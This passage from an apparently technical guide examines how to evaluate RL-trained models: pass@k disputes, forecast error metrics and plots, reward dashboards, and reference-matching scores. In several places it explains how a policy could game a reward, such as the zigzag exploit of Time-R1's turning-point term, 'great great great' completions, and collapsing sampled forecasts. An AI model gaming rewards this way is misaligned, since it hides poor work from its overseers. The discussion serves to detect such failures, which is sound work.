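| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but with 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the final model solved about 43 fewer held-out problems than the starting model. Most of the gain in held-out accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later.

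In another comparison, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, a Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while a version trained by policy gradient solved 19, all among those 23. On one set of programming problems, a trained model solved one problem that the untrained model had missed, but missed four that the untrained model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason.

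A claim that a model "could already produce" a solution should specify a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough samples it would write a correct solution to anything. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts and has a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 35% of attempts, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills in this way can let a model solve previously unsolved problems.

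### Lucky guesses, length limits and chance

Wrong reasoning can still produce the right number, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct answer at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. A language model checks each chain several times. The paper reports that flawed solutions inflate ordinary pass@k and that removing them changes the comparison between starting and trained models.

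Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning themselves for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the starting model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the starting model's success on hard problems. The automatic check covers far more answers, but the checking model can make mistakes.

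In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) asks whether reported crossings, where the trained model leads at small $k$ and trails at large $k$, could be due to chance. Yang counts a crossing as real only if a confidence band covering all values of $k$ at once shows both the lead and the loss. Four of the models that Yue and colleagues studied appeared to cross. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested. Failing the test is weak evidence that there was no loss at large $k$, because many of these comparisons were unlikely to detect a small one.

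The result also depends on the length limit. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers but only 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, the model trained from it, and DeepScaleR led at every $k$ up to 64. At 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut off and the crossing was statistically supported. Yang then used the 32,000-token limit to test four trained models on 1,060 competition problems kept separate from DeepScaleR's training set.

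| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses are real in the smaller models, but they are much smaller than the gains in accuracy. By comparison, Verma's book concludes that policy-gradient training helps models solve essentially no new problems, because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

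### Problems gained and problems lost

A net loss in the number of problems a model can solve can hide gains on individual problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of previously solved problems were no longer solved. Some of the gains may not be new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

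They argue that most updates can't improve pass@256. The value of raising $p$ for one problem is the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=1$ this is 1 for every problem. For $k=256$ it is practically zero at $p=1/8$, so a problem with one correct answer in a group of eight already counts as solved. Further training on that problem concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often and can hurt performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

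When Chen and colleagues updated only on problems for which every sampled answer was wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. These updates could only make wrong answers less likely. A method that weights problems by how much they can still add to pass@k kept the starting model's pass@256 of 78.5% on OlympiadBench, a competition test, while plain REINFORCE fell to 68.7%. The weighting method's accuracy on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

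Yang traces the losses to a small minority of problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the tests, 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve were lost in this way, and the trained model usually repeated one wrong answer. It still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning.

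ProRL was meant to show that much longer training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's evidence came from tasks where the starting model did poorly, namely puzzles with shapes formed from letters. In *RL Grokking Recipe*'s own example, a model trained in stages learned to fully solve a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies. These results are compatible with Yang's, because a model can learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles and still fail at a few competition problems it used to solve.

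Two other papers from 2026 also fall between the two positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts, the untrained model also solved all 29, but the paper accepts that sustained training can add modest real improvements. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that training a trillion-parameter model on harder problems expanded what the model could solve, but it also calls pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound".

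A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that training makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. The evidence fits that view better than either extreme. Ordinary training mostly improves reliability, and whether it also reduces breadth depends on the model, the choice of problems and how long training lasts.

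### Training on the best samples

The mismatch between average and best results was familiar before language models used chains of thought. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a network to find a formula that fits a set of data. The search ends with one formula, so the quality of the rest is irrelevant. They called this the "expectation problem" and replaced the average reward with the average of the top fraction $\varepsilon$:

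$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\geq R_\varepsilon\right]$$

Here $R_\varepsilon$ is the reward that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples exceeds. The gradient uses only samples at or above this threshold and takes the threshold as the baseline:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{risk}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-R_\varepsilon)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\mid R\geq R_\varepsilon\right]$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 1,000 formulas, the optimiser learns from only the best 50. This is called a *risk-seeking* policy gradient because the policy can produce many failures as long as it also produces a few excellent results.

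Petersen and colleagues tested the risk-seeking policy gradient on 12 standard formulas with 100 seeds each. It recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary policy gradient. For $\sqrt{x}$, the rates were 96% and 5%, but the ordinary gradient finished with the higher average reward. An operator comparing only the average reward curves for that formula would have chosen the worse method.

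The method suits graded rewards like those in the research tasks, although Si and colleagues did not test it. It works poorly when the reward can only be 0 or 1. Once more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers are correct, the threshold is 1, every $R-R_\varepsilon$ is zero and learning stops. Noisy rewards are also a risk, because the top few samples may have scored well by chance. Petersen and colleagues added noise to the reward for one formula and found that recovery remained stable, but their rewards took far less computation than those from a training experiment.

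### What to plot beside the mean

Suppose that of the 128 ideas in an epoch, 48 fail, 75 score 0.40 and 5 score 0.60. In a later epoch, 8 fail and the other 120 score 0.40.

| Summary | Earlier epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all ideas | 0.258 | 0.375 |
| Share that failed | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| Mean, ideas that ran | 0.413 | 0.400 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 99th percentile | 0.60 | 0.40 |
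| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The mean rises by 45% although the best ideas have disappeared. Plotting the failure rate separately shows why the mean rose, and plotting the upper quantiles shows that the best ideas were lost. A high quantile is steadier than the maximum because it depends less on one lucky result. The maximum also grows with the number of samples, so it can be compared across epochs only if they have the same number of samples. A curve of the best result found so far can never fall, so it can't show that the policy has stopped producing good ideas.

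For 0/1 rewards, the most useful metric to add is the share of prompts the policy never solves in a fixed number of attempts. Training groups of eight are too small to measure this, because they often contain no correct answer to a problem the policy can occasionally solve. An operator can sample, say, 128 answers per problem on a fixed held-out set at a few checkpoints. If the budget is limited, adding problems helps more than adding attempts per problem. Yang estimates that a test with about a million completions would have an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss with 4,000 problems, but only a 49% chance with 1,000 problems and four times as many attempts at each.

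A histogram of accuracy by problem shows the distribution behind the mean. In Yue and colleagues' runs, training moved many problems close to 100% but also increased the number at 0%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also counting the problems that the starting model solved and the trained model lost. If a policy gains 30 problems and loses 50, pass@k shows only the net loss of 20, but an operator with a list of the 50 can investigate them.

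## Forecasts plotted against the true series

The true value of every predicted number eventually becomes known, so an operator can compute the reward from the size of the error, without unit tests or human judges. The operator can also plot the forecast over the true series. However, errors can grow even while the reward rises, and people are bad at judging the gap between two curves.

The usual measures of error are the *mean squared error* (MSE) and the *mean absolute error* (MAE). Errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 give an MSE of 8 and an MAE of 2. The error of 6 accounts for 90% of the MSE but only 60% of the MAE.

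### A reward computed from squared error

Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning*, started with a network that they had already trained to predict share returns, adjusted for market-wide factors. They then trained it further with PPO, with GRPO, and with CMAPPO, a variant in which one agent combines the forecasts of several PPO agents. For a forecast $a$ and true values $y$, the reward was

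$$r=2e^{-\mathrm{MSE}(a,y)}-1$$

A perfect forecast receives a reward of 1, and the reward approaches −1 as the error grows. For companies in the financial sector, the best GRPO run lowered the MSE from 0.202 to 0.195 (3.5%). The rewards at those two errors are 0.634 and 0.646, so the improvement would raise the reward curve by only about 0.012.

These rewards are only illustrative, because the average reward over many forecasts is not the same as the reward for their average MSE. A policy with an MSE of 0.202 on every forecast gets a reward of 0.634. A policy that is perfect on half its forecasts and has an MSE of 0.440 on the rest averages 0.644, although its mean MSE is higher, at 0.220. The reward curve can therefore rise while accuracy gets worse. The reward also increases very little when very bad forecasts improve, and halving an MSE of 10 adds only 0.013.

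Exploration also affects the curve. If the sampled forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the central prediction, that spread adds 0.01 to the expected MSE. Narrowing it to 0.05 without changing the central prediction would lower the expected MSE by 0.0075, slightly more than the best GRPO gain.

The table shows some of the results for the financial sector. *Freezing* a layer means leaving its weights unchanged during training.

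| Model | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Before policy-gradient training | 0.202 | 0.111 |
| PPO, no layers frozen | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| PPO, 25% frozen | 0.199 | 0.114 |
| GRPO, 50% frozen | 0.195 | 0.108 |
| CMAPPO, 50% frozen | 0.237 | 0.155 |

In the first PPO run, the MSE fell by 1% while the MAE more than doubled. This can happen if a few large errors dominate the MSE. Suppose 1% of predictions are off by 4.4 and the rest by 0.07, which gives an MSE of about 0.20 and an MAE of 0.11. If training reduces the large errors to 3.8 but increases the others to 0.235, the MSE stays at about 0.20, so a reward based on it would barely change, even though the MAE rises to 0.27.

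The MAE of 0.271 may also be a misprint. All three PPO runs with frozen layers have an MAE of 0.113 or 0.114, and the paper's tables are inconsistent elsewhere. One table lists a GRPO MSE of 0.195 with an MAE of 0.108, and another lists the same MSE with an MAE of 0.196.

The starting scores also differ between tables. For industrial companies, the untuned model's MSE is 0.128 in one table and 0.120 in another, while the MSE after PPO is 0.119 in both, so the improvement is either 7% or 1%. For technology companies, the MSE after PPO is 0.126, which is better than one starting score (0.131) and worse than the other (0.124). The higher starting scores match the paper's results for models trained on a single sector, so the two tables may use different starting models.

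The paper's only figure plots the MSE of a PPO run against training time, with a dotted line for the untuned model. This is more informative than a reward curve, where an exponential compresses the error, and any point above the dotted line means training has made the forecaster worse. In another experiment, Cazaux and colleagues trained a model on financial companies alone and then tuned it on the same data, and all three algorithms raised the MSE on unseen data from 0.203 to between 0.224 and 0.279.

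The figure was the basis for choosing 500,000 training steps, but the paper does not state which data the plotted MSE comes from. If it comes from the test data, the choice inflates the final score. The figure also has no line for a forecast made without a model, so it can't show whether either version is useful.

### A forecast that repeats the last value

The simplest forecast, the *naive forecast*, repeats the last known value and can look impressive when plotted over the true series. In this example, the true series starts at 10 and the forecasts begin at the second step.

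| Step | True value | Last value repeated | Flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 | 12 |

The repeated values form the same zigzag as the true series, one step late, so the two lines seem to move together. But the naive forecast has an MSE of 2.8, while the flat line has an MSE of 1.2. Between steps 2 and 6, the naive line rises every time the true series falls and falls every time it rises. The correlation between them is −0.04. (The flat line has some help from hindsight, because 12 is the mean of all six true values.)

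The plot misleads because viewers tend to look at the horizontal distance between nearby peaks, while the error is the vertical gap between the lines at a single moment. To check whether the model is copying the previous value, an operator can shift the forecast one step earlier and recompute the error. If the error drops sharply (here it drops to zero), the model is mostly copying.

Copying is sometimes the best a model can do. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, explain this with a *random walk*, a series in which each value equals the last one plus unpredictable noise:

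$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\epsilon_t$$

No method can be expected to beat the naive forecast on a random walk, and any that appears to do so has been lucky. Stock prices, wind speed and wind power are often close to random walks. Trained models then follow the series much as the naive forecast does, and improve on it by only small percentages. A lag in the plot is therefore not proof of a bad model. The operator needs to compare the errors, for example with a skill score:

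$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{naive}}}$$

A score of zero means that the model is no better than repeating the last value. The flat line in the example scores 0.57.

The naive forecast has to suit the series. Suppose electricity demand is 20 all night and 40 all day, for 12 hours each. Repeating the midnight value for the next 24 hours gives an MSE of 200, which almost any model could beat. Repeating the previous day hour by hour gives an MSE of zero until the pattern changes. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers at leading conferences for comparing long-term forecasts of seasonal series only with non-seasonal methods. For share returns, the naive forecast is zero, which is equivalent to predicting an unchanged price. Cazaux and colleagues do not include this baseline in their tables.

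### Why an accurate forecast can look too smooth

Suppose tomorrow's demand will peak at either 8 or 9 o'clock, with equal probability, so the values at 7, 8 and 9 will be 0, 10, 0 or 0, 0, 10. A forecaster who picks one of these at random has an MSE of zero half the time and 66.7 the other half, or 33.3 on average. Forecasting their average, 0, 5, 5, gives an MSE of 16.7 either way. This halves the expected error, although the forecast matches neither possible outcome.

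The same happens with longer series. Rescale the true series to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and take a forecast with the same mean and variance whose correlation with the truth is $c$. Its MSE is

$$1+1-2c=2(1-c)$$

A flat line at the mean has an MSE of 1, so the realistic-looking forecast beats it only if its correlation with the true series, $c$, is above 0.5. Multiplying the forecast's fluctuations by $c$ minimizes the MSE, lowering it to $1-c^2$. When $c = 0.6$, the MSE is 0.80 with the full fluctuations and 0.64 with the reduced ones.

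A reward based on squared error therefore teaches the policy to flatten fluctuations that it cannot time correctly. Whether this matters depends on how people use the forecast. If the power grid in the example can supply only 8 units, demand will exceed capacity tomorrow in either case, but the average forecast never goes above 5.

### Time-R1 and rewards for shape

In *Time Series Forecasting as Reasoning*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added reward terms for the shape of the forecast. Their system, Time-R1, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that reads the last 96 values of a series, reasons in text and writes the next 96. They fine-tuned it on 300 worked examples and then trained it with a variant of GRPO that favours high-scoring completions. All the training data came from ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer.

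| Term | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| Format | −1 if the output is malformed, otherwise 0 |
| Length | Up to 0.1, depending on how many of the required values are present |
| Error | $2/(1+e^{0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}})$, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls towards 0 |
| Trend and season | Squared error of the smoothed series and of the seasonal part |
| Turning points | Up to 0.2 for matching the true peaks and 0.2 for matching the troughs |

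Accuracy can be a small part of the total reward, as in the search agent's case. Reducing the MSE from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.015 to the reward, whereas fixing the format of 5% of outputs adds 0.05 to the average reward.

The printed formulas also have two flaws. The trend and season terms add squared errors to the reward, so a worse forecast would get a higher reward, though the code presumably reverses the sign. The turning-point term counts the true peaks and troughs that the forecast matches but does not penalise false ones. A policy could exploit this by adding a zigzag of ±0.1 to a flat line, which puts a peak and a trough within one step of every true one. If the zigzag is unrelated to the other errors, it adds 0.01 to the MSE and lowers the reward by at most 0.0015, but the matched turning points could raise the reward by up to 0.4. The zigzag would be obvious in a plot of the forecast.

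Time-R1 had a lower MSE than all ten other methods in the main comparison on six of nine datasets, tied for the lowest on one, and was behind on two. On ETTh1, its MSE was 5.88, compared with 6.71 for the next best method, an untuned DeepSeek-R1. On the air-quality dataset AQShunyi, its MSE was 2% lower than TimeXer's, but its MAE was 12% higher.

Without the turning-point term, the MSE on ETTh1 rose from 5.88 to 7.86, but the table reporting this may contain copying errors. On the wind dataset, the MSE is 2316.0214 without the turning-point term and 2816.0214 without timestamps in the prompt. The corresponding MAEs are 22.3412 and 26.3412. The digits after the decimal point match on both measures, which is very unlikely for two unrelated experiments.

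Shape is still worth rewarding because different kinds of output can have similar MSEs. An appendix to the paper shows this for a copy of the previous 96 values, a flat line at the mean, and a genuine forecast. By the formula above, a copy with a correlation of 0.5 has an MSE of 1, the same as the flat line, and a forecast with full fluctuations and a correlation of 0.55 has an MSE of 0.9. The error term is 0.851 for the first two and 0.866 for the third, so it rewards genuine forecasting only slightly more.

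However, copying the previous 96 values is a strong baseline. On hourly data, 96 steps are exactly four days, so the daily peaks line up. The main comparison includes neither this baseline nor the last-value forecast. This matters most for the exchange-rate and stock-market datasets, where the last-value forecast is hard to beat.

Luo and colleagues also plot example forecasts for ETTh2, a related transformer dataset, next to those of six other models. They describe Time-R1's forecasts as more accurate and smoother. The smoothness may simply result from minimising squared error. Over the whole ETTh2 test set, Time-R1's MSE was 8.71, compared with 9.80 for the closest competitor.

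### TimeRFT and the spread of sampled futures

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRFT*, tried to prevent over-smoothing in a different kind of model. They trained MOIRAI-MoE, which other researchers had pretrained on many types of series and which produces a probability distribution over futures. Each short stretch of a sampled forecast receives an accuracy score $a=e^{-\mathrm{MSE}}$, calculated after rescaling, and a variability score $v$ for matching the local ups and downs. A third score, $f$, compares the frequencies in the whole forecast with those in the true series and gives more weight to fast fluctuations. The reward is

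$$r=0.9a+0.1v+0.01(av+af)$$

The products give extra credit to forecasts that are both accurate and realistic, but the reward depends mostly on the accuracy score. A flat line at the mean has an MSE of 1 and an accuracy score of 0.37. A forecast with realistic fluctuations at the wrong times, and no correlation with the truth, has an MSE of 2 and an accuracy score of 0.14. After weighting, the flat line leads by 0.21, and the variability score can make up at most 0.1 of that. The reward therefore still favours flatter forecasts when the policy cannot predict when the fluctuations will occur.

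Across eight datasets and four amounts of training data, TimeRFT's MSE averaged 10.2% lower than that of two supervised methods for tuning the same model, and its MAE averaged 7.0% lower. On transformer data, removing the variability score from the reward raised the average MSE from 5.04 to 5.25. Removing a filter that discards training samples that are too easy or too hard raised it to 5.33, so data selection mattered more than the variability score. On weather data from Jena, full training lowered the pretrained model's MSE from 9.89 to 9.00 but raised its MAE from 3.83 to 3.87.

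Li and colleagues make each forecast by averaging 100 sampled futures. Plotting the samples as well gives a *fan*, usually with a shaded band for the middle 50% of values at each time and a wider band for the middle 90%. The average should look smooth, but the individual samples should be as jagged as the real series. If the bands are right, the true series should fall outside the 90% band about a tenth of the time, or at roughly 10 of 96 points, so a fan that always contains it is too wide.

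Policy-gradient training can make the fan of sampled forecasts too narrow. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the unpredictable part of the future. A sample from the correct distribution has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, because both the truth and the sample vary around the mean. The average of 100 samples has an expected squared error of only $1.01\sigma^2$. TimeRFT's reward scores individual samples, so the policy can get a higher reward by moving all its samples towards the mean.

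For example, with $\sigma^2=0.4$ on the rescaled series, the accuracy score at the expected error is 0.45 for correct samples and 0.67 for samples that all equal the mean. The reward would rise by nearly half while the averaged forecast improved by only 1%, and the fan would show no uncertainty. The variability score and the KL penalty work against this, but the published figures do not show whether they are enough.

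The paper plots TimeRFT's forecasts and intervals for 20 test windows in each of three datasets and describes the intervals as sharp. Narrow intervals are an advantage only if they still contain the truth as often as they should, which the reported scores, MSE and MAE, do not measure. An operator can check this by counting how often the true final value falls inside the 90% band. With 20 independent windows, it should do so about 18 times, and if the band is correct, there is a 4% chance of 15 or fewer.

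Li and colleagues also compare the overall distribution of forecast values with that of the true values. When TimeRFT was trained in one European region and tested in another, its electricity forecasts were closer to the true distribution than those of a supervised model, with a divergence of 0.103 compared with 0.165. This shows that the forecasts cover a suitable range of values. However, the comparison ignores the order of the values, so reversing every forecast would give the same result.

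### One-step and free-running plots

A plot made under teacher forcing can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a series grows by 2% per step and a model predicts growth of 3%. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the true value before each prediction, so every point is about 1% too high and the predicted and true lines are almost impossible to tell apart. When the model continues from its own predictions instead, its forecast is 26% too high after 24 steps.

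The naive forecast shows the same contrast on a random walk. In a one-step plot, its typical error is one standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, however long the plot is, so it stays close to the true series. When it runs freely from a single starting point, the forecast is a flat line, and its typical error grows to $\sigma\sqrt{h}$ after $h$ steps, or $10\sigma$ after 100 steps.

One-step plots are appropriate when the user will receive new data before each forecast. In the training environment of Cazaux and colleagues, the true values become known after each forecast and enter the next input, so errors do not build up. That suits a trader who updates a forecast every day, but the results would not apply to a forecast made a year ahead.

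For longer forecasts, the plot should mark the last true value that the model received, which forecasters call the *origin*. The result of a test from one origin depends on what happened next in the series. Hewamalage and colleagues describe *rolling-origin* evaluation, which repeats the forecast from successively later origins with the same horizon. At each origin, the input may include true values only up to that point. Even rescaling the series by its overall mean would leak information about the future.

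### Scatter and residual plots

A scatter plot removes the time axis and shows each forecast against its true value. Perfect forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the forecast is on the vertical axis, a constant overestimate moves the points above the diagonal, and forecasts that understate the fluctuations make the cloud less steep than the diagonal.

A scatter plot of a slow-moving series can still make the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value, look excellent. If the variance of the one-step changes is 1% of the variance of a stationary series, consecutive values have a correlation of 0.995, so nearly every point falls close to the diagonal. Plotting the predicted change from the last known value against the actual change solves this problem. The naive forecast always predicts no change, so its points form a horizontal line, and a model has to predict actual movements to do better.

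A *residual* is the true value minus the forecast. Residuals plotted over time should be centred on zero and have no pattern that could have improved the forecast. In the six-value example, the naive forecast's residuals are 2, −1, 2, −1 and 2. Their mean is 0.8 because the series is drifting upwards. They also alternate in sign, so a better model could have predicted the next residual.

If demand jumps unexpectedly on the second day of a long forecast, every later residual in that forecast may be positive, even for the best possible model. To look for patterns, an operator should therefore compare residuals at the same distance ahead, such as 24 hours, across forecasts that start far enough apart not to overlap.

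### Choosing windows and horizons

Hewamalage and colleagues complain that many papers present plots of a few series as "proof" that a method works, without a simple benchmark or a meaningful error measure. Favourable plots are easy to find even for a poor model. A model that beats the naive forecast on only 40% of 1,000 test windows still has 400 that make it look good. If an operator instead picks six windows at random, the chance that all six are favourable is 0.4%.

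The operator should draw the windows at random before training, use the same ones for every checkpoint, and include the naive forecast in each plot. Viewers can also compare the plots without knowing which model produced them. The operator should still measure the error on a much larger test set.

The windows also need to cover the conditions in which people will use the forecasts. Li and colleagues reserved the last 20 non-overlapping windows of most series for validation and testing. For the transformer and electricity-demand data, each window lasts one day, so the results come from 20 consecutive days. A model that forecasts well over those 20 days might do badly in another season.

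Averaging the error over the whole forecast can hide a loss at the distances that matter most. Suppose a model forecasts four days of hourly demand, and training changes its MSE as follows:

| Hours ahead | Naive forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 25–96 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.45 | 2.40 |

The average improves by 2%, but the model's first-day forecasts have gone from better than the naive forecast to worse. A grid operator who plans one day ahead should keep the earlier checkpoint.

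Li and colleagues tested electricity forecasts ranging from one to seven days long, and TimeRFT had the lowest error at every length. Each score is an average over the whole forecast, so the seven-day score includes the easier first day. If the MSE grows in proportion to the distance ahead, the seven-day average is about half the error at the end of the week. TimeRFT already calculates a separate reward for each stretch of the forecast, so its training program could plot accuracy by distance ahead with almost no extra work.

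## Generated text and drawings set beside their references

A generated sentence or drawing that differs from its reference may be wrong, just as good, or better, and an operator has to look at the output to find out which. For a forecast, the gap from the true series can be calculated as a number.

### What a reward line, a heat map and a table add

Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* shows the dashboard from an early run with TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The run trained a GPT-2 model to complete film reviews in a positive tone, given their first few words. A sentiment classifier scored 256 completed reviews per step.

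The dashboard's line plot showed the average reward rising, which the article interprets as the model learning to write positive reviews. Strictly, the plot shows only that the classifier rated the reviews as more positive.

A heat map showed the distribution of rewards at each step. Scores covered a broad, mediocre range in the first ten steps, and a solid band of high scores appeared later. The heat map can distinguish reward distributions that have the same average. An average of 1 could mean that every review scored 1, or that two thirds scored 3 and the rest −3. In the second case, the low scores might all come from prompts that begin with a complaint. Hugging Face warns that the prompt can dominate the score, and suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone.

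The third display was a table of prompts, outputs and rewards, which can show why a score is high. If the policy starts producing "great great great" because it scores 2.9, the line and the heat map will both look excellent, but anyone reading the table will see the problem. The table had no reference column because a film review has no single correct ending.

TRL's current GRPO trainer logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward, but its list of metrics doesn't include a heat map. It logs completions only if the operator turns this on, and then records a sample every ten steps by default. A reward function can add its own columns and metrics. Logging the 10th and 90th percentiles of the reward would show much of what the heat map did.

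One of the examples in Hugging Face's manual adds two columns, one for the correct answer and one for the answer extracted from the completion. The example code reads a boxed answer only up to the first closing brace, so if the policy correctly answers `\frac{1}{2}`, the program extracts `\frac{1` and gives the completion a reward of zero. On the reward curve this looks like a wrong answer, but the two columns side by side make the extraction error obvious.

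NeMo RL, an NVIDIA training library, has a setting for how many validation samples to print. If the validation prompts are not used in training, these samples also show how the policy responds to new prompts.

### A sign error that ran overnight

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), from the OpenAI project whose labelers liked copied sentences, also describes a training run that failed in a way anyone reading a sample would have noticed. The policy was being trained to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Its reward was the reward model's score $r$ minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. A code change reversed the sign of the score.

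Reversing the whole reward would have paid the policy for drifting away from natural language, and it would have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for that term and the policy maximised

$$-r-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Training therefore pushed the policy toward the worst-rated text that was still fluent. Labelers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

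A curve of the reward that the optimiser received would have risen through the night, and the KL penalty would have limited the divergence. Reading any one output from late in the run would have revealed the fault, since they all shared it. Labelers were rating new outputs while the policy trained, but they had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting labelers halt training, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production.

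A test before training could have caught the bug sooner. Hugging Face recommends checking that simple positive and negative examples get suitably different rewards. In this case, the operator would have had to check the final number that reaches the optimiser, because the bug was in the code that used the reward model's scores.

### Why matching a reference is not correctness

Suppose the reference is "The meeting was moved to Tuesday". Besides exact match, the table shows *edit distance*, which here is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference.

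| Output | Exact match | Words matching by position | Edit distance | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was moved to Thursday | No | 5 of 6 | 1 | No |
| They will meet on Tuesday instead | No | 0 of 6 | 6 | Yes |
| the meeting was moved to Tuesday. | No | 4 of 6 | 2 | Yes |

The wrong answer is the closest to the reference by both graded measures. Counting character edits makes this worse, because changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" takes only two edits in a 32-character sentence. All three outputs fail exact match. Ignoring capitals and punctuation would make the last one match, but accepting the second and rejecting the first requires judging their meaning.

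Ziegler and colleagues' summaries show the same conflict on real data. The table gives each policy's average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the reference, and how many of 30 summaries made only claims supported by the source.

| Training | ROUGE, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11.9 | 8 | 31.1 | 19 |
| Human feedback | 11.2 | 26 | 28.7 | 29 |
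| Supervised, then human feedback | 12.5 | 11 | 31.6 | 20 |

The policy trained only on human feedback had the lowest ROUGE scores but by far the most accurate summaries. They were accurate because it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and a copied sentence usually stays true. The other two policies paraphrased more and often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

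The researchers judged accuracy themselves and may have been able to guess which policy wrote each summary, because copied text is easy to recognise. Even so, bias is unlikely to explain a difference between 8 and 26 out of 30. An accurate summary can still miss the main point. The labelers preferred the copying policy's summaries to the human references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick to do.

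Judging meaning therefore requires a precise question and the right material for comparison. To find false claims in a summary, a judge needs the source article; the reference summary helps little. The team also proposes asking judges to describe a problem or suggest a correction instead of giving a rating. Two people may disagree about which of two faults is worse but agree that both are real.

### Teacher-forced scores on a counting task

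Word-by-word matching makes a model look even better under teacher forcing, when the evaluator gives the model the true earlier words. Verma warns about this in a chapter on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes in which a vision-language model has to count objects.

The teacher-forced score can mislead, partly because most words in an answer may be easy to predict. If the reference is "There are 7 objects in the picture", a model that ignores the picture and always predicts 5 still gets six of the seven words right, or 86%. Its count is correct only when the picture contains five objects.

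Teacher forcing also keeps mistakes from carrying forward, as it does in forecasting. If the model lists the objects before counting them, it is given the true list, so it only has to count the entries.

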